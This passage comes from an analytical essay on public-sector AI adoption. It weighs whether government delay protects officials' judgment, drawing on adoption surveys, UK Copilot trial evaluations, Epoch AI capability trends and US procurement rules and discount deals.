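The Luddites are an awkward example for Jedlička, who concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Power looms spread anyway, as the postponement view would predict. Differences in adoption speed between countries also fit that view, unless adoption levels off at a lower point in some of them. The screenwriters are a better example because they sought enforceable rules. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They argue that resistance is hard because the pressures reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing the politicians and the public who might restrain them. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit described recurring ways that thoughtful people avoid the argument.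 That may be true of some critics, but it does not answer Jedlička's point about organised resistance.

### Where the argument is strongest and weakest

The case for eventual deference is most convincing in war, finance and cyber defence. An enemy can exploit a bad military decision within hours, long before voters can respond to it at an election. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that armed forces without AI would be outmatched, and that states would come to depend on AI through a series of small, sensible decisions to save time or money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that financial markets could become too fast for people to take part in. In cyber defence, if an official must approve each blocked connection, an attacker may copy the files before the system acts. Speed matters less for larger choices, such as whether to go to war or rescue a bank, which leaders can sometimes take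 days to make.

The argument is weakest on questions of value. Suppose a town council must close either its swimming pool or two of its libraries. An AI system could estimate the savings and the number of people affected, but no later event would prove which choice was right, so it is unclear what better advice would mean. A town that chooses badly will not be conquered by a rival, and local services generally face little competition because few people move house over a library. Councils do run short of money, however, and can automate parking permits or benefit forms to save on staff, so cost could lead them to defer to AI on routine work even where competition would not.

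The fuel subsidy falls in between. Anyone can compare a forecast of fuel prices with the actual price each month, and a ministry whose forecasts were repeatedly less accurate than the AI system's would find it hard to defend them. That comparison can't settle how much hardship poor households should bear for the sake of a smaller deficit. Officials could defer to the AI system on prices and keep deciding about hardship themselves, but only if the system reports the two separately, which a recommendation to make two cuts over eighteen months does not do.

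## The case that delay leaves governments weaker and rushed

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that waiting itself does damage. The prediction that slow ministries will eventually defer leaves this damage out, treating a ministry that gives in after ten years as if it still had the staff, skills and powers it had when it first held back. Her essay for the research group Forethought is about the US federal government, mainly its civilian agencies, although she thinks much of it applies to other democracies.

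Delay also leaves agencies unprepared when something goes wrong. Before an agency can use AI to check whether companies follow safety rules, it has to train staff, hire and vet specialists, and update sensitive systems. It can't do all that in the week of a crisis, and AI may make crises arrive faster. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks built products that many of their regulators could not understand.

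Vaintrob also expects power to move away from elected government. Like Kulveit and colleagues, she thinks companies that profit from AI could spend the money on political influence. Companies that sell AI could also use their position as suppliers to avoid oversight. Power could shift within the state too, without anybody planning it, because an agency that can handle more work tends to take on more responsibility. She reports that the Defense Department accounts for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts.

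Her warning about hurry matters most for human judgment. Pressure to automate builds while agencies hold back, until a crisis or a change of priorities pushes them to adopt AI quickly. They then have little time to test systems that are more capable than the ones they passed over, and therefore more dangerous to run untested. Fewer companies may also be selling these systems by then.

Suppose the oil price doubles in a week and the finance ministry signs an emergency contract for an AI adviser on the fuel subsidy. In the earlier example, review by practised officials did more good than harm unless the AI system's error rate was below about 9%. Officials who have never checked such advice might catch only a quarter of the mistakes instead of half, and wrongly overturn 10% of the good recommendations instead of 5%. If the system is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, they would correct 5 and spoil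 8. Their review would do more harm than good at any error rate below about 29%, so the minister would have a sound reason to tell them to stop. These numbers are also invented, but they show how delay without practice could lead to more deference than early adoption would have.

### When a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

Vaintrob expects the distance between government and private firms to widen. Firms that succeed with AI gain money and experience, which make the next project easier. She adds that if AI improves at a faster-than-linear rate, a government that stays a fixed time behind will fall further behind in capability. The arithmetic is simple:

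capability gap = lag × average pace of progress during the lag

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an agency using models 18 months behind the best would be about 21 points behind. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130), a leading model in mid-2024, and GPT-5 (150), which led in August 2025.

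At a steady 14 points a year, though, the gap stays at 21 points. Epoch AI describes the trend since September 2024 as linear, so on this measure the condition in Vaintrob's claim was not met over those two years. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the gap would widen to 28 points after six months, 35 after a year and 42 after eighteen months, and then stop growing. It would keep growing only if the pace kept rising or the lag lengthened.

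The pace of frontier AI progress has already nearly doubled once, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. At those rates, an 18-month gap would have grown from 12 points to more than 22. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for the years before 2023 are very uncertain.

The 18 months are an assumption, and index points don't measure how well a ministry decides. An office that sorts letters may do well with an old model. The gap matters more where officials face someone with a newer model, such as a company whose AI has drafted its case to a regulator or a hacker attacking a government network. It also affects how big a change officials face when their agency catches up. At the current pace, staff who get a new model every year adjust to 14 points of improvement at a time, and staff who wait five years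 adjust to 70.

### The risks of adopting early

Vaintrob wants agencies to be selective about the AI they buy. She warns that people who control a government's AI systems could use them to steer decisions or reach sensitive data, that automated military systems could escalate a conflict, and that rival states might speed up their own adoption in response. Even steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks, or make them want more automation than their agencies can safely handle. She considers "faster or slower?" too crude a question and prefers measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff and organizing government data. In case agencies stay slow anyway, she suggests preparing tested tools and teams of outside experts who could join the agencies in an emergency.

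The most serious objection from readers who replied to the essay online was that officials who depend on AI will become reluctant to restrict it, because they would be hurting themselves. A finance ministry, for example, would lose its AI adviser if parliament banned the underlying model. The ministry might still judge fuel prices sensibly, but its judgment about AI companies would be compromised. A critic quoted in *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance* (2025) made the same complaint about Humphrey, a set of AI tools for British civil servants, saying that the government could not regulate AI companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings".

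Vaintrob shares the worry but thinks companies would have even more influence over a government with no expertise of its own, or with only one supplier. Events in the United States partly support her view. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes press reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude in a military operation, through a contract with the software company Palantir. Nevertheless, the Pentagon later designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A customer with other suppliers can risk losing one. The episode doesn't show that officials would be as tough on AI companies in general, or that such toughness reflects good judgment.

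One reader found it plausible that gradual adoption is safer than a sudden rush but pointed out that the essay offers no evidence. The criticism is fair because Vaintrob does not compare agencies that adopted gradually with agencies that rushed. The Dutch student-grants department adopted computers gradually and still ended up with no officials involved in ordinary cases. Gradual adoption may well prevent security breaches and botched systems without leaving people with more say.

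The same reader asked why a conspicuous failure would make an agency want more AI. Vaintrob answered that she meant failures caused by slowness, such as foreign hackers exposing how weak government systems are, or an attack that an agency was too slow to prevent. On this account, a crisis leads to hurried adoption when people blame it on old methods. A crisis blamed on software could have the opposite effect.

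### Whether agencies use the time to learn

An agency can benefit from waiting if it uses the time to learn from other people's mistakes, train its staff and decide which judgments to keep making itself. The argument that delay weakens governments assumes they don't prepare in this way, and American evidence suggests that many federal agencies are doing too little.

Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal job listings for technical staff since 2016, and just under 3% of them mention AI. The share rose from zero in 2016 to around 8% in 2024, after a White House order to recruit AI specialists. The number of listings that mention AI then fell as the second Trump administration cut the workforce and hiring in general declined, even though the administration was telling agencies to adopt AI faster. Some of the specialists may also have left within a year or so of arriving, because new federal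 employees are easier to dismiss during their probation, but Brookings could not establish how many. Listings are an imperfect guide to skill, because a statistician can know a great deal about AI even if her job description doesn't mention it.

Agencies also learn less than they could from what they buy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, said they were not ready to share lessons from AI purchases because their policies did not require anyone to collect them. One agency might discover which contract terms secure its rights to data, or which tests a supplier should have to pass, and the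 next would have to work this out again. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. Some officials also told GAO that they had trouble getting data scientists to help them evaluate contractors' proposals.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a similar gap in its records on policy advice. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the ministry, answering a freedom of information request, said it keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. Some staff may check carefully, but without knowing which documents AI helped to write, the ministry can't find out which kinds of AI advice turned out to be wrong or whether its staff are getting better at noticing errors.

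### Reliance on suppliers

According to Brookings, contractors take part in 72% of the AI uses that US agencies have fully deployed, and agencies build the other 28% entirely in-house. Agencies explain how they developed fewer than half of all their AI uses, and these shares cover only those. Among projects not yet in service, contractors and in-house teams have roughly equal shares. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, in which case the deployed shares will change as newer projects mature. Or agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to make it work at scale. Researchers could tell which explanation is right by following the in-house projects for a few years, but not from a single year's figures.

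Britain's suppliers are also largely foreign. In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, raising concern that Britain relies too heavily on American technology, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026). The same magazine reported in November that ten of eleven Cabinet Office AI tools rely on US models. By then, a House of Commons committee had cited the American restrictions as evidence that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The underlying cloud computing is also concentrated. In 2023/24, 95% of British public bodies spent money on the largest cloud companies, according to The Next Web (2026).

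This evidence supports both sides. A ministry that adopts AI late, in a hurry and without its own specialists will probably take whatever the dominant supplier offers, as Vaintrob fears. But a ministry that has not yet adopted it still employs people who can do the forecast themselves, and a foreign government can't cut off its access to them. Delay protects a ministry from dependence as long as it keeps those people. If it cuts their posts because it expects software that then arrives years late, it will have neither the staff nor the software in the meantime.

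### Old procedures without new tools

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that the US government has been in a similar position for decades. Administrative law governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Caputo writes that, from the railway regulators of 1887 onwards, new technologies repeatedly made agencies more capable and harder for outsiders to understand. Courts and Congress responded by demanding records, reasons and consultation. Each round added procedures and removed few of the old ones. Changing one number in the national standard for fine-particle air pollution recently took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 public comments.

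Caputo argues that since 1985 officials have mostly got new procedures without the new abilities that earlier generations gained alongside them. Internet use went from under 1% of Americans in 1990 to 93% in 2023, but agencies largely put their existing forms and files online and kept working as before. Caputo accepts that procurement rules, caution and tight budgets played a part, but thinks that procedure is the deeper cause. An agency that redesigns its work has to change rules that organised groups have learned to use, and some of those groups will sue. Companies that sell tax software, for instance, have lobbied against simpler ways to file a return. Caputo calls the result "the worst of both worlds", because the public bears the burden of accumulated procedure without the benefits that technology might have brought. Meanwhile, the companies that agencies regulate use better tools than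 the agencies have.

This challenges the argument that slow procedures are worthwhile safeguards. Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but Caputo thinks agencies listen mainly to those who can afford to sue, so a construction company has more influence over a pollution rule than children with asthma. Slow procedures may then protect the judgment of lawyers on both sides more than that of the official who signs the decision. But Caputo's account is a legal history and does not measure how much procedure contributed to the stagnation. Britain has different administrative law and has also struggled with government IT, which suggests that American procedure is not the whole explanation.

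Caputo wants agencies to adopt AI and courts to start checking whether agencies have audited their systems to a set standard. An agency would keep a file on each system it used, showing its purpose, tests and versions, and a significant change of model could require new procedure. These changes would make AI-assisted decisions easier to oversee, but like the audits that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, they wouldn't by themselves ensure that officials keep judging individual cases.

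### What good use of delay would look like

The most direct evidence of whether a ministry had used a delay well would be a test of its officials. In the first year of the delay, the ministry could give its economists fifty AI recommendations, ten of them with planted errors, and repeat the exercise with new examples just before it adopted the system. If the economists caught four errors the first time and eight the second, without rejecting more of the good recommendations, they would have used the time well. A ministry that had learned from the delay could also produce records of the mistakes from its trials, the decisions it had reserved for people, and a contract that allowed it to change supplier. Low adoption alone is consistent with both preparing and doing nothing.

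Drug regulation offers a famous example of delay put to good use. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the pharmacologist and doctor who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. While she waited, she came across a British report of nerve damage in patients and asked the company about that too. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Kelsey's task of deciding whether others could sell a product was easier than learning to check advice that her own office relied on. But the delay worked because a qualified person used it to ask specific questions, whereas if the application had just sat in a queue for those months, the public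 would have been protected only until its turn came.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade may offer a small example of delay used well with AI. Lambert (2025), one of the department's data scientists, wrote *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*. A self-hosted model runs on computing resources that the user controls, so staff can test one version for as long as they like without a supplier replacing it. A ministry would want staff with this kind of skill before it took AI advice on anything important. For the delay to count as well used, the officials who read the advice, most of whom are not data scientists, would need to learn the skill too.

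## How far governments lag behind private firms

Delay can protect officials' judgment, or waste their time, only if governments do adopt technology later than firms. In *Idea to retire*, a Brookings commentary from about a decade ago, the public administration scholar Stuart Bretschneider calls this lag a myth that grows with each new wave of technology. He says that few studies have compared the two sectors directly, and that the ones that have found government ahead.

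### Governments as early users of computers

US census officials counted the 1890 population with punched-card machines invented by Herman Hollerith, a former census employee. In 1951 the Census Bureau took delivery of the first UNIVAC, one of the earliest computers on the market. General Electric installed one for its payroll about three years later. The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which linked its first computers in 1969. Most firms did not get online until the 1990s, partly because the publicly funded network that carried much of the early traffic restricted commercial use.

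Public bodies can evidently move first when they have an enormous task and the money for it. But a national census is unusual work, and ARPANET was a research project, so neither has much in common with a ministry choosing software for its policy staff. Firms were not always behind, either. The British catering company J. Lyons built its own computer and began using it for routine office work in 1951, the year the Census Bureau received its UNIVAC.

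Bretschneider's own evidence is about ordinary offices. In a 1993 study, he and Dennis Wittmer found that personal computers had spread further in government organisations than in firms, and suggested that the same might have been true of large computers twenty years earlier. In 2015 Arizona State University surveyed more than 3,000 workers about social media. Among government employees, 59% said their organisation formally used it, compared with 55% in private firms. This 4-point gap is small, and if each sector had supplied 1,000 answers, chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in fourteen.

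He attributes governments' lead to their size and the amount of information they handle. Banks, insurers and other firms that also handled a great deal of information were the most like governments in their use of personal computers. He also argues that written rules, which people usually blame for slowness, can help a tool spread because new staff learn from them what to use it for.

Staff could adopt personal computers and social media one office at a time, without replacing systems such as the one that pays pensions. They can adopt chatbots the same way, so Bretschneider's findings are a reason to expect only a small lag in individual use of AI. The findings are weaker evidence about AI that an agency has to build into its procedures.

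### What public and private employees report

The best direct comparison comes from the polling company Gallup, which regularly surveys a random sample of US employees (23,717 in February 2026). *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis, March 2026) compares the public and private sectors using answers from the last quarter of 2025. Frequent use means using AI at least a few times a week, and occasional use means using it less often but at least a few times a year.

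| Gallup, last quarter of 2025 | Public employees | Private employees |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI at work | 43% | 41% |
| Frequent use | 21% | 25% |
| Occasional use | 22% | 16% |
| Say their employer has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |
| Frequent use where the employer has adopted AI and managers support it | 65% | 80% |
| Frequent use where the employer has adopted AI and managers give little support | 37% | 44% |

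Government is slightly ahead of private firms in the share of staff who use AI at all, but only because more of its staff use it occasionally. It is behind on frequent use and further behind on strategy. The last two rows suggest that hesitant managers don't fully explain the gap, because frequent use was 15 percentage points lower in the public sector even where the employer had adopted AI and managers supported it.

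Government's larger share of desk jobs makes it look better in these figures than it would in a comparison of similar jobs. Kemp, in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, reports that 66% of US employees in jobs that people could do from home used AI at work, against 32% in other jobs. Frequent use was 40% and 17%. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly desk jobs, so each extra 10 percentage points of desk jobs should raise a sector's figures by roughly this much:

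any use: 0.10 × (66 − 32) = 3.4 points

frequent use: 0.10 × (40 − 17) = 2.3 points

Suppose the share of desk jobs were 15 percentage points higher in the public workforce than in the private one. (This number is invented, and the true one depends on how one classifies teachers, nurses and police officers.) If government staff behaved like other people in the same kind of job, government should be about 5 points ahead on any use and 3.5 points ahead on frequent use. It was actually 2 points ahead on any use and 4 points behind on frequent use, so on a like-for-like basis it would trail by about 3 points on any use and 7.5 points on frequent use.

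Government also lags behind some other office-based industries in AI use. Kemp reports that 64% of employees in finance and 62% in professional services used AI, compared with about 41% to 43% in a group of industries that included government.

Small differences in these surveys deserve some caution. Kemp puts frequent use among all employees at 26% for the same quarter, which is higher than the figure for either sector. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, so the sector figures must rest on a somewhat different group of employees or a different weighting. The two-point government lead on any use is too small to show that government is ahead. The 16-point gap on strategy is much larger, but it is hard to interpret because more private employees reported a clear AI strategy (53%) than employees in general reported any AI at their employer (38%). Gallup may have asked about strategy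 only where the employer had already adopted AI, in which case the gap describes only the adopters in each sector.

### How the choice of survey changes the answer

The lag appears far longer in a survey for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, but most of the difference probably reflects who answered and what they were asked. Only a quarter of more than 1,000 public employees in twelve US states said they used generative AI for work. The institution contrasts this with the private sector, where it says two thirds of workers used generative AI in early 2024, about 40 points more. The two-thirds figure comes from a different source and is far above the 41% that Gallup found among private employees nearly two years later.

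The Hoover survey is more useful for showing how AI use varies within government. In higher education, 71% of staff and 60% of faculty used generative AI. In the courts, social work, prisons and policing, the share ranged from zero to 13%. A single percentage for "government" therefore averages public universities, where use is common, with prisons, where it is almost absent.

Senior public employees used AI the most. Gallup found the same pattern across the whole economy in late 2025, when 69% of leaders used AI at work, compared with 40% of employees who managed nobody. Part of the difference is that leaders are more likely to have desk jobs. Senior officials matter most for policy advice, though, and the public-sector average probably understates how many of them use AI.

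International figures are higher but harder to interpret. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries and found that 74% said they used AI, most of whom had started within the past year. Only 18% thought governments were using AI very effectively. The index rated Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India as the most advanced, and Germany, France and Japan as the most cautious. Britain and the United States were in between, with uneven adoption.

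The survey had no private-sector comparison, so it can't measure a lag. German officials may be slow to adopt AI because they work for the government or because German employers in general are slow. The survey also found more AI use among US public servants than Gallup did. In Public First's sample, 76% used AI in their personal lives and 72% of those also used it at work, so at least 55% of the whole sample (0.76 × 0.72) used it at work, compared with 43% in Gallup's. Google sponsored the project, which recommends that governments buy more cloud-based AI and train staff with help from technology companies. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the finding that officials are keen on AI but their governments use it badly, although that doesn't make the finding wrong.

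### What US agencies report about themselves

Surveys of employees mainly measure individual use. The best public record of institutional adoption in the United States is the inventory of AI use cases that each federal agency must publish. Brookings analysed the inventories from 2023 to 2025 alongside job listings, official memoranda and interviews with technologists at eight agencies. Forty-one agencies reported more than 3,600 use cases in 2025, up 69% from 2024 and five times as many as in 2023.

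The 13 largest agencies reported 76% of these uses, an average of 211 each. The 17 midsize agencies averaged 48. The 11 small agencies that reported any averaged five, and the small agencies together accounted for 2% of the total. Brookings attributes these differences partly to the agencies' different missions and partly to their unequal capacity to experiment. An official at a small regulator may therefore work at an agency with almost no approved AI even though the federal total is rising quickly.

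Nearly 60% of the uses for which agencies gave a stage were still in a pilot or had not reached deployment. Either slow progress or rapid growth could produce this figure. The 69% rise in entries means that at least 41% (1 − 1/1.69) of the 2025 entries were new that year, and new projects usually start as pilots. The number of 2024 pilots that had since entered service would be a better measure of progress. The combined lists lacked consistent identifiers, so Brookings matched uses by agency and name, and could match just over 1,000 between the two years.

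The counts have other weaknesses. Agencies report on themselves, and clearer instructions from the White House budget office probably account for some of the growth. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, although the Defense Department holds most federal AI contracts. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical software such as R and Stata as AI, occasionally more than once, while others left it out. Each entry counts once, whether it is a chatbot for 100,000 staff or a program that one laboratory uses.

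Inventory entries contain little information about how far people follow the AI. The most relevant category is "high-impact" uses, where the output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. Agencies put 445 uses, about 12% of the total, in this category in 2025. The 2024 test was broader and covered any system that controlled or significantly influenced such an outcome. Under the newer test, agencies removed the label from 32 uses that had an equivalent label under the older one, in more than half of the cases because the output was not the principal basis for the decision.

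Agencies also interpret the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement left out tools whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled its tools high-impact while noting that officers did not rely on the output alone. An official who approves nearly every recommendation could also honestly claim not to rely on the output alone. The 12% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often officials defer to AI, even within the agencies that report.

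The inventories show that institutional adoption is growing fast from a low base. They can't show how far government trails private firms, because no comparable public list exists for American companies.

### What the British trials found

British departments have published unusually detailed evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In the largest evaluation, 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations received licences for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

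That average is based on people's own estimates. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose a range, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and the analysts used the midpoint of each range. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer. The trial had no comparison group, and the Government Digital Service could not establish how people spent the time they saved.

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, used a stronger design. It compares 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusts statistically for their jobs, personal characteristics and keenness on AI, and estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The lower figure may mean that simple estimates exaggerate the benefit, although the two evaluations also asked different questions of different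 people. The department acknowledges that the answers were self-reported, that many users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and that nobody measured their work before the trial. Staff in job centres received no licences, so the result applies only to head-office work.

A third evaluation looked more closely at what people did with the tool. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences, about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff, and asked everyone to keep a diary for a week. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), based partly on 300 of these diaries, found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Colleagues without licences had not noticed an improvement either. Some users said they spent the time on strategic work, and others mentioned training sessions or a walk at lunchtime. The evaluators say that productivity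 was not a main subject of the study and that they collected little data on it, so the result is inconclusive.

Microsoft's usage data show that licence holders at the department averaged only 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If usage had been the same across government, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to produce the 26 minutes a day reported in the larger trial. Copilot could save that much time on a long report, but it is unlikely to do so on an email. Respondents in the larger trial were probably heavier users, since 82% said they used Copilot at least several times a week.

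The three trials are not independent, because both departments also took part in the cross-government experiment. The trials took place in late 2024 and early 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since, so the minutes saved would probably be different today.

### Time saved and judgment kept

The Department for Business and Trade collected some evidence on whether officials still judge for themselves, which time savings and hours of use don't show. In about half of the cases where staff used Copilot to write an email or summarise a meeting, they said they spent less time checking the result than they would have without Copilot. Some of the time saved therefore came from checking less. This may be harmless for a routine email, but a minister who missed a meeting may rely on the summary.

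Evaluators also watched staff carry out short tasks with and without Copilot and marked the results blind. Staff with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, against nearly 42 for those without it, and scored higher for accuracy. In the spreadsheet analysis, staff with Copilot took longer, 25 minutes against about 20, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy against 2.7. There were only 11 sessions for four kinds of task, so differences in individual skill could explain much of this. But users had reported in the diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, which suggests that they may not notice when the tool makes their work worse.

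Policy staff were among the more sceptical users. In the cross-government trial, they said Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources containing conflicting opinions. Policy and legal staff at the Department for Business and Trade found it useful for simple tasks but less suitable for the core of their work. Earlier software had also made less progress in weighing competing interests than in processing forms. Newer models may handle conflicting opinions better, so the complaint is weak evidence that the limit will last.

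### The lag in months and the lag in institutions

The gap in percentage points can be roughly converted into time. According to Smart Cities Dive, frequent use among US public employees rose from 10% in 2023 to 21% in late 2025, or about 4.4 points a year over roughly two and a half years. At this pace, government would need about 11 months to close the 4-point gap with private firms, or about 20 months to close the 7.5-point gap found after adjusting for desk jobs.

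These are estimates for one country, and the second depends on an invented share of desk jobs. They also assume that public employees will eventually use AI as often as private ones do now. If police officers and social workers have less use for it, part of the gap will remain. Still, for individual use of AI, the American evidence suggests a lag of months or perhaps a couple of years. That is far shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take to spread through the economy, and it would not give officials much extra time to exercise their own judgment.

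Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 53% of all US employees used AI at work in August 2026 and 32% used it frequently, but it doesn't compare the public and private sectors as a whole. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. It ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries, which presumably include government. Government therefore still seems to be well behind the firms whose work most resembles its own.

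The lag in institutional adoption is probably longer, but there is less evidence for it. Public employees are less likely than private employees to say their organisation has a clear AI strategy, and in the Hoover survey 51% did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Private firms have also adopted AI more slowly than their own staff. Kemp notes in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that adoption by US employers grew more slowly than use by individuals until the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, the share of employees who said their employer had adopted AI rose from 41% to 47%, and by August it was 49%. If private firms account for most of that rise and government agencies have not kept pace, the institutional gap is now wider than when Gallup last compared the sectors.

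A finance ministry could have no AI strategy and only one AI pilot in its inventory while most of its senior economists consult a chatbot every week. Its official records would not show how much of their judgment came from the chatbot.

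## Procurement rules, budgets and old computer systems

An official can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a US agency that wants to build AI into its procedures has to find the money, hold a competition, check the system's security, sign a contract and connect the software to computers that may be decades old. These steps exist to protect taxpayers, suppliers and the people whose records the agency holds. Any protection they give to officials' judgment is unintended and applies only to AI that has to go through these steps.

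### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a US agency that pays disability benefits wants an AI system to read medical files and recommend which claims to approve. It hopes to start in October 2028, when the government's 2029 fiscal year begins. Agencies start planning their budgets about 18 months before a fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *The Executive Budget Process Timeline*. The agency would therefore begin planning in spring 2027 and send its request to the White House budget office that September, about 13 months ahead, on the schedule in CRS's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*.

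This long run-up lets elected representatives control spending, but it also forces the agency to estimate the cost of using AI models that nobody has built yet. Congress often hasn't passed a budget by October, and stopgap funding generally doesn't let agencies start new projects. An agency with room in its existing IT budget can avoid most of this wait, so the delay matters mainly for large new projects.

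The agency then has to define what it needs, study the market and invite offers. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) explains that a 1984 law requires the agency, with certain exceptions, to let any qualified supplier compete. Competition protects suppliers from favouritism and gives the agency a chance to refuse a bad price. Army officials told GAO that they had rejected a proposal to license AI targeting software for a combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

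GAO measures the time from inviting offers to awarding the contract. At the Defense Department in 2022, it found a median of 255 days for contracts and orders worth $50 million or more, and 29 days for those between $250,000 and $50 million. The larger ones took 70 days longer than in 2019. These figures exclude time spent before the invitation. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract can take two years in the slowest cases, partly because internal approval can take up to a year.

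Security checks have become much faster. FedRAMP, a federal programme run by the General Services Administration (GSA), assesses the security of cloud services so that many agencies can rely on the same review. GSA (2025) reports that authorisation took more than a year on average in mid-2024 and about five weeks by August 2025. FedRAMP (2025) describes the five weeks as its typical review time, so the figure probably excludes the supplier's own preparation. AI services can use a fast track if they can meet its requirements within two months of qualifying (GSA, 2025). The disability agency would still need one of its own officials to authorise the system before anyone used it on medical files.

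The contract determines who owns the data, who tests the system and what happens when the agency wants to leave. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they couldn't share an AI system's damage assessments with state governments because they hadn't secured the rights when they signed. Another FEMA team, which needed AI to help communities plan for disasters, ordered through an existing contract because it couldn't meet its deadlines with a new one. The existing contract's terms didn't let the team require the supplier to test the system after the award, which left officials with less evidence on whether to trust the AI.

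If the disability agency waits 18 months for its money and then takes the Defense Department's median time for a large contract, the whole process will take about 26 months. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, the best models would improve by about 30 points in that time, which is 1.5 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The agency could reduce the problem by buying access to whichever model is current instead of naming one in the contract. GAO found that agencies already often buy AI as a service rather than as a product.

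### The one-dollar deals

A central buyer can remove the purchasing obstacle quickly. In August 2025, GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers with agreed prices. Under federal rules, an order that follows the catalogue's procedures counts as fully competed, so an agency doesn't have to run a new competition open to every supplier. The first cut-price offer came a day after GSA announced the additions, according to GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). It made ChatGPT Enterprise available for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), and the Claude and Gemini offers followed within about two weeks.

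Those deals were part of OneGov, a strategy under which GSA negotiates for the whole government. In September 2026 GSA announced new terms for ChatGPT. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported new terms for Claude in October, and Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported an extension of the Gemini deal in November.

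| Model | Price from August 2025 | Terms by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage charges for 27 months from October 2026 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage charges |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Same price until 28 February 2027 |

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. That figure includes everyone with access, whether or not they used the tools. GSA also credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion of savings. A discount saves money only if the agencies would otherwise have bought the same licences at full price, and many would surely have bought fewer.

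GSA says it made the deals so that agencies could try AI before committing to a lengthy acquisition. The health department's experience suggests what may happen when such a trial ends. The department rolled out Claude to all of its staff in December 2025. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, reported that in October 2026, shortly before the $1 deal expired, the department planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition and hold a broader competition later. Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, reported that the purpose was to keep Claude running for the department's staff. Staff had therefore been using Claude for months before the department held the competition that is supposed to help it choose a tool.

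Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, had warned of this in March. She argued that the costs of a promotional price come later, when staff depend on the tool and the agency has lost its bargaining power. She told a webinar that most people stay with the software they have because moving is such a pain. The new terms only partly confirm her warning. Agencies now have to pay for what they use, but they still get large discounts on ChatGPT and Claude and don't have to commit to a minimum. Because the catalogue has three suppliers, agencies can also threaten to switch, although the threat is weaker if staff have spent a year building their work around one of them.

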